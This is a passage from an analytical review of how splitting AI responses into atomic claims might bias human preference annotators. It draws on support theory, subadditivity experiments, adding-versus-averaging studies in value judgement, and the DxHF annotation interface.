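This formula pulls estimates towards 0.5. It raises the estimates of improbable events, lowers those of probable ones, and leaves an estimate of exactly 0.5 unchanged.

Now suppose that an event with probability P consists of n separate parts, only one of which can happen. The error-free probabilities of the parts add up to P, but each estimate brings its own d. The totals are

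Sum of the parts: (1 − 2d)P + nd

The whole: (1 − 2d)P + d

Difference: (n − 1)d

The parts therefore add up to more than the whole, and the excess grows with the number of parts. For the causes of death, there are three parts and a gap of 0.15, so 2d = 0.15 and d = 0.075. On this account, people misread about one remembered episode in 13. Solving the formula for P gives the estimates they would have made without errors:

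| Cause of death | Average judgement | Without random error |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18% | 12% |
| Heart attack | 22% | 17% |
| Other natural cause | 33% | 30% |
| Sum of the three | 73% | 59% |
| A natural cause | 58% | 59% |

The last two rows now have to agree, because the gap between them determined d. The fit shows that a modest error rate would be enough to explain the result, but not that error was the cause.

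The model fits other evidence better. If two events are the only possibilities, their error-free probabilities add up to 1, and the average estimates add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d, which is also 1 for any value of d. This explains the medical students' total of 99% for survival and death. Costello and Watts object that support theory had to assume separately that the two estimates add up to 1. The objection is partly fair, since support theory's ratio formula builds this result in, while in their model it follows from the errors. Neither account explains the low totals that Macchi and colleagues found for two-way splits.

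Costello and Watts also made a prediction that is harder to get from other theories. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Each of the four estimates is biased, but two are added and two subtracted, so the biases should cancel. In data from two experiments, the average was close to zero, as predicted. If people used rules of thumb that distorted each judgement differently, there would be no reason for the distortions to cancel so closely.

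Other kinds of mental noise can have a similar effect. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) assume that people judge probabilities from a sample of possibilities that come to mind. Their model also implies that the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole, that the excess grows with the number of parts, and that it disappears when there are only two possibilities.

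The doctors' answers fit the simple error model less well. For the actress with abdominal pain, the probability of one remainder and the total for its four pieces differed by 0.19, so 3d = 0.19 and d is about 0.063, which is encouragingly close to the value for the causes of death. The calculation is rough because the doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%, a constraint the model doesn't include.

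The estimates for the heart patient are harder to explain by random error. Four outcomes that cover every possibility should add up to 1 + 2d, so a total of 164% requires d to be 0.32, meaning that the physicians misread almost one episode in three. But an average estimate can never be lower than d, since misreadings alone would give even an impossible event an estimate of d. The physicians' average estimate for death in hospital was only 14%, so d can be at most 0.14 and the total at most 128%, which is below the confidence interval that Redelmeier and colleagues report. The groups were small, and physicians may have made errors at different rates for different outcomes. Still, it looks as if something besides random error, such as neglect of the unlisted outcomes, raised these estimates.

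A fixed error rate also does not easily explain the enhancement effect. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. The probabilities added up to more when the evidence implicated all five suspects more strongly. With a fixed d, the total should have been 1 + 3d in both cases. Support theory predicts the increase because its discount on the unlisted suspects grows as the evidence gets stronger.

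Random error can't explain implicit subadditivity. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" refer to the same remembered episodes. Costello and Watts assume that a person checks each remembered episode once for the event, with the same chance of error however complex the event is. The two descriptions should therefore get the same average estimate. This prediction agrees with the experiments in which typical examples made no difference, but not with the homicide and trial problems, where the list raised the judgement, or with the experiments in which atypical examples lowered it.

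Random error of this kind can't explain all of these results, even if longer descriptions cause more of it. A larger d pulls an average estimate toward one half but can't push it past. It would raise the estimates of events below 0.5, which might account for some of the increases. But when Hadjichristidis and colleagues named an atypical example, the average fell from 56.2 to 44.6, on the other side of one half. The example must have changed what people thought about.

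Explicit subadditivity is therefore robust, at least when there are three or more possibilities, although researchers disagree about how much of it comes from neglect of unlisted possibilities and how much from random error. Implicit subadditivity is contested. The clearest cases are two problems in which the list could remind people of something, but in many other experiments a list had no effect or lowered the judged probability. The direction of the effect seems to depend mainly on whether the listed components are stronger or weaker than those people would have thought of themselves.

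## From probabilities of events to the quality of a response

The experiments on unpacking asked people how likely something was, whereas an annotator decides which of two responses is better. No published work seems to have applied support theory to that decision, so any link between the two is an inference. The matching formulas give it some initial support, but a response differs from an event in ways that can change or even reverse the prediction.

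### A shared formula

With s(A) = exp(r_A), support theory's ratio formula is the Bradley–Terry formula, as noted earlier. *A Strength Model of Probability Judgments for Tournaments* (Koehler, 1996) points out a version of this equivalence. Its model gives each basketball team a single strength and uses the support ratio to predict how likely fans think the team is to win. Koehler calls the model "formally equivalent" to a model of choice that Luce published in 1959. The only difference is that Luce's model describes how often people choose an option, while Koehler's describes the probabilities they state. Luce's model is the Bradley–Terry model under another name, and Wickelmaier's software package, *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, fits them as one.

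Koehler's model can also represent an advantage unrelated to strength, such as playing at home. The fans judged 20 games among five teams, with each pair meeting once on each team's court. On average, they rated a team's chance of winning 17.7 percentage points higher at home than away. Koehler multiplied the home team's strength by the same factor for every team. With that factor and one strength per team, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in the average judgements.

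Splitting a response into claims could multiply its support by a constant factor, as playing at home may do for a team. If splitting A multiplies its support by k, the odds in favour of A become k × s(A) / s(B), and the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by ln k, as it would if the score r_A rose by ln k. The constant factor is only a convenient description, though, because Koehler found that a model in which the home team gained a fixed number of percentage points fitted the judgements equally well.

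The shared formula doesn't show that splitting has any effect. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model assume that a response has one score, however an interface displays it. In support theory, support belongs to a description and can change with its wording. The question is which assumption better describes judgements of quality. The lack of a number in a preference label doesn't rule out applying support theory, because *Support Theory* also covers ordinal judgements, in which people rank hypotheses without giving probabilities.

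### How large a shift could be

Redelmeier and colleagues asked physicians about abdominal pain. The physicians gave an unlisted remainder a probability of 50%, but gave its parts a total of 69% when they were listed. The odds rose from 1 to 69/31, so k is about 2.2 and ln k is 0.80. If splitting raised the odds of choosing one of two equally good responses by the same factor, 69 annotators in 100 would choose it instead of 50. If it did this for the worse response in a pair where 73 annotators in 100 choose the better one, the difference in scores would shrink from 1 to 0.2, and only 55 would choose the better one.

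This is probably too much to expect when annotators see the claims but give one preference. The 69% is the sum of four separate judgements. Some of the rise may also come from the number of options on the form, whereas an annotator chooses between two responses however many claims the responses contain. Judgements of a list as a single item are a closer comparison, and in those k can be less than one. If the figures are treated as percentages, the fall from 56.2 to 44.6 for atypical examples such as horses gives a k of about 0.63 and an ln k of −0.47.

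An interface would normally split both responses. Equal factors then cancel, as they did for homicide and accidental death, so only the difference between ln k_A and ln k_B matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each listed claim raises a response's support by 5%. In the bread example, the four claims in response A multiply its support by 1.22, and the nine in response B multiply its support by 1.55. If 60% of annotators preferred A when they read paragraphs, 54% would prefer it when they saw the lists. If the extractor cut the same text of B into twelve claims, A's share would fall to 50%. This further four-point drop is a claim-count effect, since the content hasn't changed.

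When annotators score the parts, the number of claims can matter much more, depending on the formula. If all the claims are equally good and their supports add up, B wins with a probability of 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%. With twelve claims instead of nine, the probability is 75%.

Shi and colleagues instead put each response's total score inside the exponential of the Bradley–Terry formula. They simulated annotators with a language model, which scored the helpfulness of each claim from 0 to 1. If every claim scores 0.5 and the simulated annotators' consistency is set to 1, the totals are 2 for A and 4.5 for B. B then wins 92% of the time, or 98% if it has twelve claims. Shi and colleagues describe the total as an average, but the formula they print is a sum. A true average would be 0.5 for both responses and would give each a 50% chance, whatever the number of claims. They also left out pairs that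 differed by more than 30 words, which would have limited the problem in their simulation.

### "Or" and "and"

In support theory, an unpacked description joins its items with "or". A death is a homicide if an acquaintance *or* a stranger caused it, so every item on the list is another way for the description to be true. But a response joins its claims with "and", as Response B does with its nine statements, so every extra claim is another way for the response to be wrong.

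Splitting an event into stages that must all occur can lower people's estimates of its probability. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* discusses statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A forum post by TFD, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, argues that splitting an event into alternative ways it could happen can raise the estimate, because someone who slightly overestimates each of many alternatives and adds them up will greatly overestimate the total. Neither piece reports experiments, but the arithmetic in both is sound.

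If an annotator is 95% sure of each of B's nine claims and treats them as independent, the probability that all nine are true is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If an extractor divides the same text into twelve claims and the annotator again gives each one 95%, the probability falls to 54%. To keep it at 63%, the annotator would have to give each of the twelve claims 96.2%. Few people could make such a fine adjustment, so a formula that multiplied annotators' ratings would penalise B for being divided into more claims.

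People who judge a conjunction as a whole don't multiply the probabilities of its parts, and added detail can even make it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, also asked people about Linda, the outspoken and socially conscious woman mentioned earlier. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fitted Linda's description.

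The mention of Boussingault could help response B in the same way, because a knowledgeable writer might include such a detail. But it can't make B more likely to be right throughout. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, report that people often overestimate the chance that several things are all true, and that more experience with the separate events did not reduce this. Splitting a response might therefore correct an overestimate of the chance that all its claims are true.

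### The annotator's question

Besides whether every claim is true, an annotator might consider whether the response contains something useful and whether it contains an error. Both are "or" questions, since the answer is yes if it is yes for the first claim, or the second, and so on. Support theory therefore predicts that unpacking will make people more likely to answer yes to both, even though usefulness counts in favour of the response and an error counts against it.

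Suppose an annotator reads the last three sentences of response B as a paragraph and assigns a support of 3 to "they contain something useful" and 7 to the alternative, which gives a probability of 30%. If listing the five claims in these sentences multiplies the 3 by 1.5, the probability rises to 4.5 / (4.5 + 7), or 39%, which makes B look better. With the same numbers, the probability that the sentences contain an error would also rise from 30% to 39%, which would make B look worse.

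In the earlier illustration, 60% of annotators initially preferred A, and each claim added 5%. If annotators look for useful content, A's share falls to 54%. If they look for errors instead, and suspicion counts against a response in the same proportion, A's share rises to 66%.

Some of that rise could be an improvement, because claim 9 is false and an annotator may notice it only in the list. To isolate the bias, one would have to replace claim 9 with a true statement. Any remaining shift towards A would come from annotators having nine lines of B to be suspicious of instead of four.

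Fact-checking software can apply the error question as a strict rule. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested language models on checking short claims against supplied evidence, either whole or split into parts. When a claim was split, the system rejected it if it found any part unsupported. In the setting with the largest gap, checking claims whole scored about four points higher on F1, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. This was mainly because the splitting system rejected more claims that the test set labeled as supported, although some of those labels were faulty or ambiguous. The result illustrates the direction of the effect, but it came from the rule rather than from an annotator's psychology.

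Shi and colleagues asked people which response was more *helpful*, and that question doesn't reduce to either of the others. Annotators probably consider both useful content and errors. As a rough model, let u be the weight an annotator puts on useful content and e the weight on errors. Then

Shift towards B in log-odds = (u − e) × (ln k_B − ln k_A)

In the 5% illustration, the second bracket is 0.24. If u is 0.7 and e is 0.3, the shift is 0.10, and A's share falls from 60% to 58%. If the weights are equal, the share doesn't change even though the splitting has affected both judgements, so an experiment that collected only overall preferences could miss both effects.

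The effect also depends on which claims are listed. Most of B's additional claims have little to do with why bread goes stale, so they are poor examples of "something useful". In the experiments on pets and diseases, naming poor examples lowered the judgement. The list might therefore make B seem less useful than the paragraph did. Similarly, a list of claims that all look safe could make an annotator less suspicious of errors, because none of them is a typical place for one.

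### What the annotator can already see

A list of claims has little to remind annotators of when they can read the whole response. Shi and colleagues' interface makes that easy by keeping the original text next to the claims and highlighting a claim's source passage when annotators point at the claim.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who recommends splitting on the grounds that annotators skim and forget. If they do, a list can remind them of statements they missed, and some labels will change. These changes would be corrections, because the annotators were supposed to consider those statements. If annotators read everything carefully, the list has nothing to correct, so any shift in labels would have to come from attention, reading effort or the assumption that someone listed the claims for a reason. None of these gives annotators new information about the response, so a shift among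 careful readers is better evidence of bias than the same shift among hurried ones.

A list of claims can also distract people from the text. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study praised the interface but warned that users might not read the text as a whole, and that analysing the claims alone could be misleading. How misleading the claims are depends on how the extractor changed the text.

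### When extraction changes the content

Support theory compares two descriptions of the same event. For the theory to apply to annotation in the same way, the list of claims must have the same content as the original response. If the content differs, annotators may have good reason to label the two differently.

Extractors often break this condition. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied an extraction method designed for biographies to medical answers. One sentence said that "if the tests are rare or uncommon", the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. The method turned it into three claims, including "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", neither of which the answer asserted. In a manual check of three answers, 17 of the method's 75 claims had lost a condition or qualifier in this way, and 18 were redundant. The sample is tiny, but redundant claims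 matter here because they lengthen the list without adding content.

Across 300 answers, the same method averaged 28.6 claims per answer, Huang and colleagues' own method averaged 13.6, and a third averaged 3.9. The third method found no claims in 15% of the answers, although nearly all of them should have contained some medical information. So when two extractors produce lists of different lengths, the lists often differ in content too, and comparing their labels would not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

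Other checks found fewer problems. In *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, a manual check of 120 split passages found faults in 11. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and none of the passages had lost content altogether. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested three extractors on 200 long answers, using two language models as judges. Between 90.6% and 98.5% of the claims kept the meaning of the source, depending on the extractor and the judge. At these rates, if errors are independent, a list of nine claims has a 13% to 59% chance of containing at least one altered claim.

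A list of accurate claims can also lose the links between them. The user in the bread example asked *why* bread goes stale faster in a fridge. The third sentence of both responses begins "Bread therefore goes hard faster", but claim 4 omits "therefore", so the list contains the right facts without presenting them as an explanation. This probably hurts A more, because the explanation is all it offers. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) uses an extreme version of the problem, in which summaries of television episodes and books are altered so that the individual claims are correct but the overall story is not. Someone who saw only a list of those claims might find nothing wrong.

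Careful instructions can help. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to identify causes, conditions, contrasts, negations and attributions before it splits anything. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires the claims to cover the whole sentence, keep every person or thing it names and avoid near-repetitions. But a claim that makes sense on its own may need words that the response didn't contain. The extractor in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) can turn "John has called for peace" into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets at least show which details the model inferred.

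*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a split that preserves a text's truth can still change what readers infer from it. It may therefore be impossible to keep the content exactly the same, although a person could come close by joining or dividing a few statements by hand.

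If a list of claims leaves out a condition that the response stated, an annotator who marks the response down for the omission has judged the list correctly. But the label is wrong, because the developer attaches it to the original response. Extracting the claims more accurately would fix this error, but not a shift in judgments caused by the list format or the number of claims.

### Predictions

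The predictions below are inferences. They assume that people judge quality in the same way they judge probability, and that the list of claims has the same content as the response. The column for equal counts also assumes that splitting changes the support for both responses by the same factor, which may not be true if one response has much stronger claims than the other.

| Format | Annotator's question | Equal claim counts | More claims for B than for A |
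|---|---|---|---|
| Claims shown | Which response contains more useful material? | No shift | Small shift towards B, but towards A if B's additional claims look weak |
| Claims shown | Which response is more likely to contain an error? | No shift | Small shift towards A, but towards B if its additional claims look safe |
| Claims shown | Which response is better overall? | No shift | Small shift in either direction, or none if the effects on usefulness and errors cancel |
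| Parts scored | Is this part useful? (The formula adds up the useful parts.) | Little or no shift | Larger shift towards B |
| Parts scored | Is this part wrong? (The formula counts errors or rejects a response that has any.) | Little or no shift | Larger shift towards A |
| Parts scored | How good is this part? (The formula averages the ratings.) | Little or no shift | No shift from the count alone, but a shift towards A if the additional parts get low ratings |

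## Experiments on adding and averaging in judgements of value

A preference label is a judgement of value, not of probability, and psychologists have studied value judgements directly. In a few experiments, they varied how much detail they used to describe the same thing. In many more, they added something mediocre to something good. The addition sometimes raised the value people gave the whole and sometimes lowered it, depending largely on whether they saw a second option at the same time.

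### The same thing in more detail

Van Boven and Epley (2003), in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*, extended support theory from probability to value. In one of their experiments, listing the components of something bad made it seem worse. Some people read that pollution from an oil refinery caused "all varieties of respiratory diseases", and others that it caused "asthma, lung cancer, throat cancer, and all other varieties of respiratory diseases". Both descriptions cover the same illnesses, but the people who read the list set higher compensation, according to Liu, Li and Sun (2014), in *Unpacking a time interval lengthens its perceived temporal distance*.

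This result is closer to the claims-shown format than most of the work on probability, because people judged the list as a single item, with its parts joined by "and". But two of the three named diseases are cancers, which are much worse than the colds and coughs that "respiratory diseases" might otherwise bring to mind. The probability experiments suggest that strong examples like these are the most likely to raise a judgement. We can therefore infer little from this result about a list of weak items, such as response B's remarks on Boussingault and sourdough.

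Liu, Li and Sun's own experiment avoids this problem, although it measured perceived length instead of value. They asked 122 students to mark on a line how long various periods felt. Half of the students read descriptions such as "from June 1st to September 30th", while the others read versions that also mentioned July and August. The periods felt longer in the detailed versions, clearly so in four of the five questions. In the question with the largest effect, the average mark was 4.9 centimetres from the "very short" end for the shorter description and 7.0 centimetres for the detailed one. The students would have known that July comes between June and September, so attention is a better explanation than memory. The same would be true for annotators who can see the whole response.

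Detail doesn't always make bad things look worse. *Alternation between different types of evidence attenuates judgments of severity* reports three experiments in which people rated how serious the damage to an orchard was. Ratings rose less steeply with the amount of damaged fruit when both mould and insects had caused the damage than when only one of them had. They also rose less steeply when the two kinds alternated often than when each came in one long run. If errors in a response work the same way, a list that mixes several kinds of error could make them seem less serious.

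*Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit* (Xiao, 2025) includes a study with Joy Lu which found that people planned to do more of a task when it was divided into subcategories, and that dividing a task made them more likely to choose it over another. Xiao and Lu's explanation is that the same amount of work seems less effortful in pieces. A simple transfer of support theory would instead predict that the work would seem greater. The finding shows that splitting can affect a choice, but Xiao and Lu's explanation may not apply to annotators, because they aren't choosing which response to carry out.

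### Splitting the criteria

Decision analysts use a procedure similar to scoring a response on several criteria. They list what matters to a person, such as pay and location in a choice of job, and weight each item so that the weights add up to one. They then score every option on every item and add up the weighted scores. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight.

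Weber and colleagues found this bias with several weighting methods. It was somewhat smaller when they worked out the weights from people's overall judgements than when people weighted the attributes one by one. By analogy, this supports the earlier prediction that preferences will shift less when annotators are shown the claims than when they score each part.

Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to attention and ease of recall, much as support theorists explain unpacking. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* assumes instead that people start by giving every attribute in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. This resembles the even split that may have influenced the doctors' answers about abdominal pain.

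Suppose an annotator cares equally about accuracy, relevance and clarity, but starts by weighting every line on the form equally and moves only halfway towards these true weights. If accuracy has one line, it gets 33% of the weight. If the form divides it into two lines, each starts at 25% and moves halfway towards 17%, ending at 21%, so accuracy gets 42% in total. With three lines, it gets 47%. In the bread example, dividing accuracy would help A, while dividing a criterion such as "breadth of information" would help B. If this explanation is right, asking for the weights of the three main criteria before dividing them should prevent the problem.

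The bias is less regular than these figures suggest. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. One proposed reason is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, add that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend towards even weights. A group can therefore seem to have a bias that few of its members share. But a developer who scored responses with the group's average weights would still be using distorted ones.

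### When a good addition lowers the value

If people added up the values of an object's parts, any part worth more than nothing would raise the total. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) tested this with an iPod Touch and a cover, offered with or without one free music download. On average, people would pay $242 for the package without the download and $177 for the package with it, the opposite of what adding would produce. The size of the gap is very uncertain because only 42 people gave prices, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $4 to $126.

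Weaver and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging. People form one impression of the package, and a mildly good part lowers the impression that a very good part would make alone. They also describe an earlier experiment by Yadav in which people rated an excellent bed more favourably on its own than with a fairly good chest.

People who put packages together don't seem to expect this. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 12 participants to make the iPod package seem as valuable as possible, 11 included the download. Response B reads as if its writer had the same instinct and kept adding to a good answer.

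Chernev and Gal (2010), in *Categorization Effects in Value Judgments*, found averaging even in estimates of calories, which add up. People estimated that a hamburger had 761 calories, but that the same hamburger with a broccoli salad had 665. A separate group estimated that the salad alone had 67 calories, so people didn't think it had negative calories. Adding a cookie instead of the salad raised the estimate to 859. Chernev and Gal propose that people sort foods into healthy and unhealthy, balance one against the other, and infer the calories from the overall impression.

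Their third experiment compares seeing the parts of a meal with judging each part. In one comparison, all participants saw the same cheeseburger and salad, each named and pictured. Those who estimated the calories of the whole meal gave 819 on average. Those who estimated the two items separately gave 949 for the burger and 132 for the salad, or about 1,080 in total. So people averaged even when they could see both items, unless they had to judge each one separately. The two methods gave nearly the same total for a cheeseburger with cheesecake, where there was nothing healthy to balance against the burger. If annotators behave similarly, listing the claims in a response may not change how they combine the information, but asking them to rate every claim would replace their way of combining it with the developer's formula.

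In a fourth experiment, a short exercise beforehand changed the result. Some students first compared pairs of foods, such as a cake and an apple, by how healthy they were. They then estimated fewer calories for a cheeseburger with a carrot and celery salad (511) than other students did for the cheeseburger alone (597). Among students who had compared the same pairs by size, the estimate was higher for the meal (681) than for the burger alone (576). An annotation interface might have a similar effect. Numbering the claims, or printing "9 claims" above a response, draws attention to size and could encourage adding, while marking claims as good or bad could encourage averaging.

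### One option or two

Most people in these experiments judged a single package or meal. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call this separate evaluation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. In joint evaluation, people see several options at once and compare them. Rating one response is a separate evaluation, whereas a preference label comes from a joint one, at least in principle.

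Adding and averaging can give opposite answers. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set.

| | Larger set (31 intact, 9 broken) | Smaller set (24 intact) |
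|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Students who saw both sets | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that a set with nine broken pieces is flawed. People who see both sets can also easily notice the seven extra pieces. The same reasoning would apply to response B. An annotator who sees it alone may not know whether nine claims is many for the question, but will know that an answer with a false claim is flawed. B's extra material is easy to see when A is beside it.

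Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, tested the difference in four studies across several contexts. People averaged when they judged one option and added when they judged two side by side, so mildly favourable information hurt an option judged alone and helped one judged beside another. In one study, law professors judged candidates for a faculty post, some of whom had publications in middle-tier journals as well as one in a higher-tier journal. The extra publications lowered the professors' opinion of a candidate they saw alone and raised their opinion of the same candidate when they saw another alongside. Hsee had expected the reversal to be weaker among people who can judge the important quality without a comparison. Law professors presumably know what a middle-tier publication is worth, but their expertise did not eliminate the reversal.

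Another study varied the amount of mildly favourable information. Each additional piece raised the judgement by a similar amount in joint evaluation and lowered it in separate evaluation. This does not fit a literal average well, because an average would fall in shrinking steps. For example, adding items worth 0.3 one at a time to an item worth 0.8 lowers the mean to 0.55, then 0.47, then 0.43. "Averaging" therefore probably describes the direction of the effect better than the calculation people make. The last study traced the difference between joint and separate evaluation to a change in reference points, which fits Hsee's account that each option becomes the standard for judging the other.

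*Reversed better-than-average effect in direct comparisons of nonsocial stimuli* reports a related preference for larger sets. When people compared a single attractive item directly with a set of several, they judged the single item less attractive. The experiments used only attractive items, so they don't show what happens when some items in the set are bad.

These results imply that pairwise labels should favour a response padded with mildly useful material more than ratings of single responses do. A developer who collected both kinds of data on A and B could find that B, the padded response, won the comparison but A got the higher rating, even if every annotator was careful.

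The contrast may be weaker in practice, because two long responses are harder to compare than two sets of plates. An annotator may form an impression of A, then one of B, and choose between the impressions. This would be partly separate evaluation even though both texts are on the screen. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, earlier studies found that people take longer over joint evaluation, compare attributes more and reason more in terms of quantities. Short claims side by side make such comparisons easier. Splitting could therefore make the evaluation truly joint and, on Weaver and Garcia's evidence, move annotators from averaging towards adding, though nobody appears to have tested this.

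It is unclear whether joint or separate evaluation gives the better label. Hsee argues that joint evaluation agrees more often with objective quality, because people notice differences they would otherwise miss. He also argues that separate evaluation often predicts people's later experience better. In his example, a novelist asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic reads both, but the public will read only the published one and might have preferred the other. Someone who asks a chatbot about bread also usually gets one answer, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to its accuracy, since a user who sees only B may never learn that claim 9 is false.

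### Adding and averaging the bread claims

Adding and averaging give different winners for A and B. In an invented example, an annotator values each of the four core claims at 0.8, each of B's four marginal claims at 0.3, and the false claim at −0.6.

The sum for A is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the sum for B is 3.2 + 4 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 3.8. With these sums as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, B wins 65% of the time. The means are 0.80 for A and 3.8 / 9 = 0.42 for B, and with these as the scores, A wins 59% of the time. The change of winner is informative, but the two percentages don't show which effect is stronger, because sums and means have different scales.

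Under adding, the four core claims cancel because both responses contain them. B wins if its marginal claims add more value in total than the error subtracts, and here they add 1.2 while the error subtracts 0.6. An annotator who subtracted more than 1.2 for the error would choose A under either rule. Under averaging, B's extra claims help it only if they average more than 0.8, so even true and fairly interesting additions count against it.

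The next table changes one thing at a time. In the second row, the annotator misses the error and values claim 9 at 0.3, like B's other additions. In the third, the annotator catches the error, but the extractor splits B's marginal material into three more claims, which the annotator also values at 0.3 each.

| | Sum for B (A has 3.2) | Result if annotators add | Mean for B (A has 0.80) | Result if annotators average |
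|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine claims, error caught | 3.8 | B wins 65% | 0.42 | A wins 59% |
| Nine claims, error missed | 4.7 | B wins 82% | 0.52 | A wins 57% |
| Twelve claims, error caught | 4.7 | B wins 82% | 0.39 | A wins 60% |

If annotators add up the values of the claims, splitting the same text into three more claims helps response B exactly as much as missing the error does. If they average the values, splitting has little effect. The number of claims should therefore affect labels more among annotators who add, unless they assign less value to smaller claims.

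### How far CVs and dinner sets resemble responses

The dinnerware has nearly the same structure as the bread example, since one option contains everything in the other, plus some acceptable extras and some bad ones. The CVs resemble annotation in another way, because the professors were experts judging written information and had to decide how much each item counted. It is therefore reasonable to expect both adding and averaging among annotators.

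But evidence that people tolerate broken saucers in a joint evaluation doesn't show that they would tolerate a false statement. The broken pieces were worth roughly nothing, and a customer could throw them away. A false claim can do harm, because a user who doesn't know that claim 9 is false may put bread in the fridge because of it. Weaver and colleagues did find their pattern in packages with negative features. If annotators average faults in the same way, a trivial error listed beside a serious one could make a response look less bad than the serious error alone, but no one has shown this for errors of fact.

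Hsee also told the students which pieces were broken, whereas an annotator has to find the false claim. Splitting could therefore lower B's value by exposing the error, while also raising it by encouraging the annotator to add up the other claims. In the table, catching the error lowers B's sum by 0.9, but switching from averaging to adding changes the winner whether or not the annotator catches it.

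The extra items in these experiments are also more useful than B's marginal claims. Seven more cups and saucers let the buyer serve more people, and another publication is further evidence of a candidate's ability. B's marginal claims do little for the user, and annotators who keep the question in mind might value them at zero or less, so that A scores higher whether they add or average. A plate is also just as useful whatever else is in the box, but A's core claims work as an explanation only together, and a sum or mean of their separate values leaves this out.

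## An experiment in which annotators saw the claims and gave one preference

Shi and colleagues seem to have run the only published experiment in which people saw the claims in two responses and then gave a single preference. They were testing whether their interface, DxHF, helps annotators, and found that people who used it agreed with existing labels slightly more often. The results only partly answer whether splitting responses into claims biases annotators, because the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

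### The interface

An annotator first sees the two responses as ordinary text. Clicking a "decompose" button moves the texts to the sides of the screen and opens the two lists of claims between them. The annotator can close the lists at any time.

The interface also guides the annotator's attention. A language model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and less relevant claims appear in lighter grey. Lines join similar claims from the two responses, and GPT-4 writes a keyword for each line. The claims keep the order of the original text unless the annotator sorts them by relevance.

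In the bread example, lines would join the four claims that A and B share, and B's five additions would have no lines. The claims about Boussingault and mould would probably fade. Claim 9 is false but would probably stay dark, because it is about bread going stale in a fridge and the relevance score doesn't measure truth.

### The decomposition principle

Shi and colleagues base DxHF on the decomposition principle, which holds that people judge a complicated matter better if they divide it into parts. They take the principle from *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), which gives three reasons for it: people who work through the parts consider more factors, a calculation combines the parts better than people can in their heads, and errors in the parts should partly cancel, since some will be too high and others too low. Armstrong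 and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest where people knew least.

The researchers gave 151 students up to five estimation problems, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Some students estimated the total directly. Others estimated the population, the percentage who smoked, how much each smoker used and so on, and the researchers calculated the total from their answers. The divided version was less accurate in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly more accurate in nine. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the calculated ones. Dividing the problem made almost no difference to accuracy on the easiest problem, the number of American families, and the most difference on the hardest, the number of postcards that schoolchildren had sent in for a radio contest.

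This is a good argument for helping annotators with long responses. They often feel unsure, and nobody expects them to weigh nine statements precisely in their heads.

However, Armstrong and colleagues' experiment combined the parts by arithmetic, so it is more like scoring claims separately than showing them to annotators. DxHF leaves the combining to the annotator, so the second reason no longer applies. The third is also weaker, because annotators don't give separate ratings whose errors could cancel. That leaves the first reason, that people who see the parts will consider more of them. The estimation problems also had a known structure, since dividing the population by the average family size gives the number of families, but no formula gives a response's helpfulness from the helpfulness of its claims.

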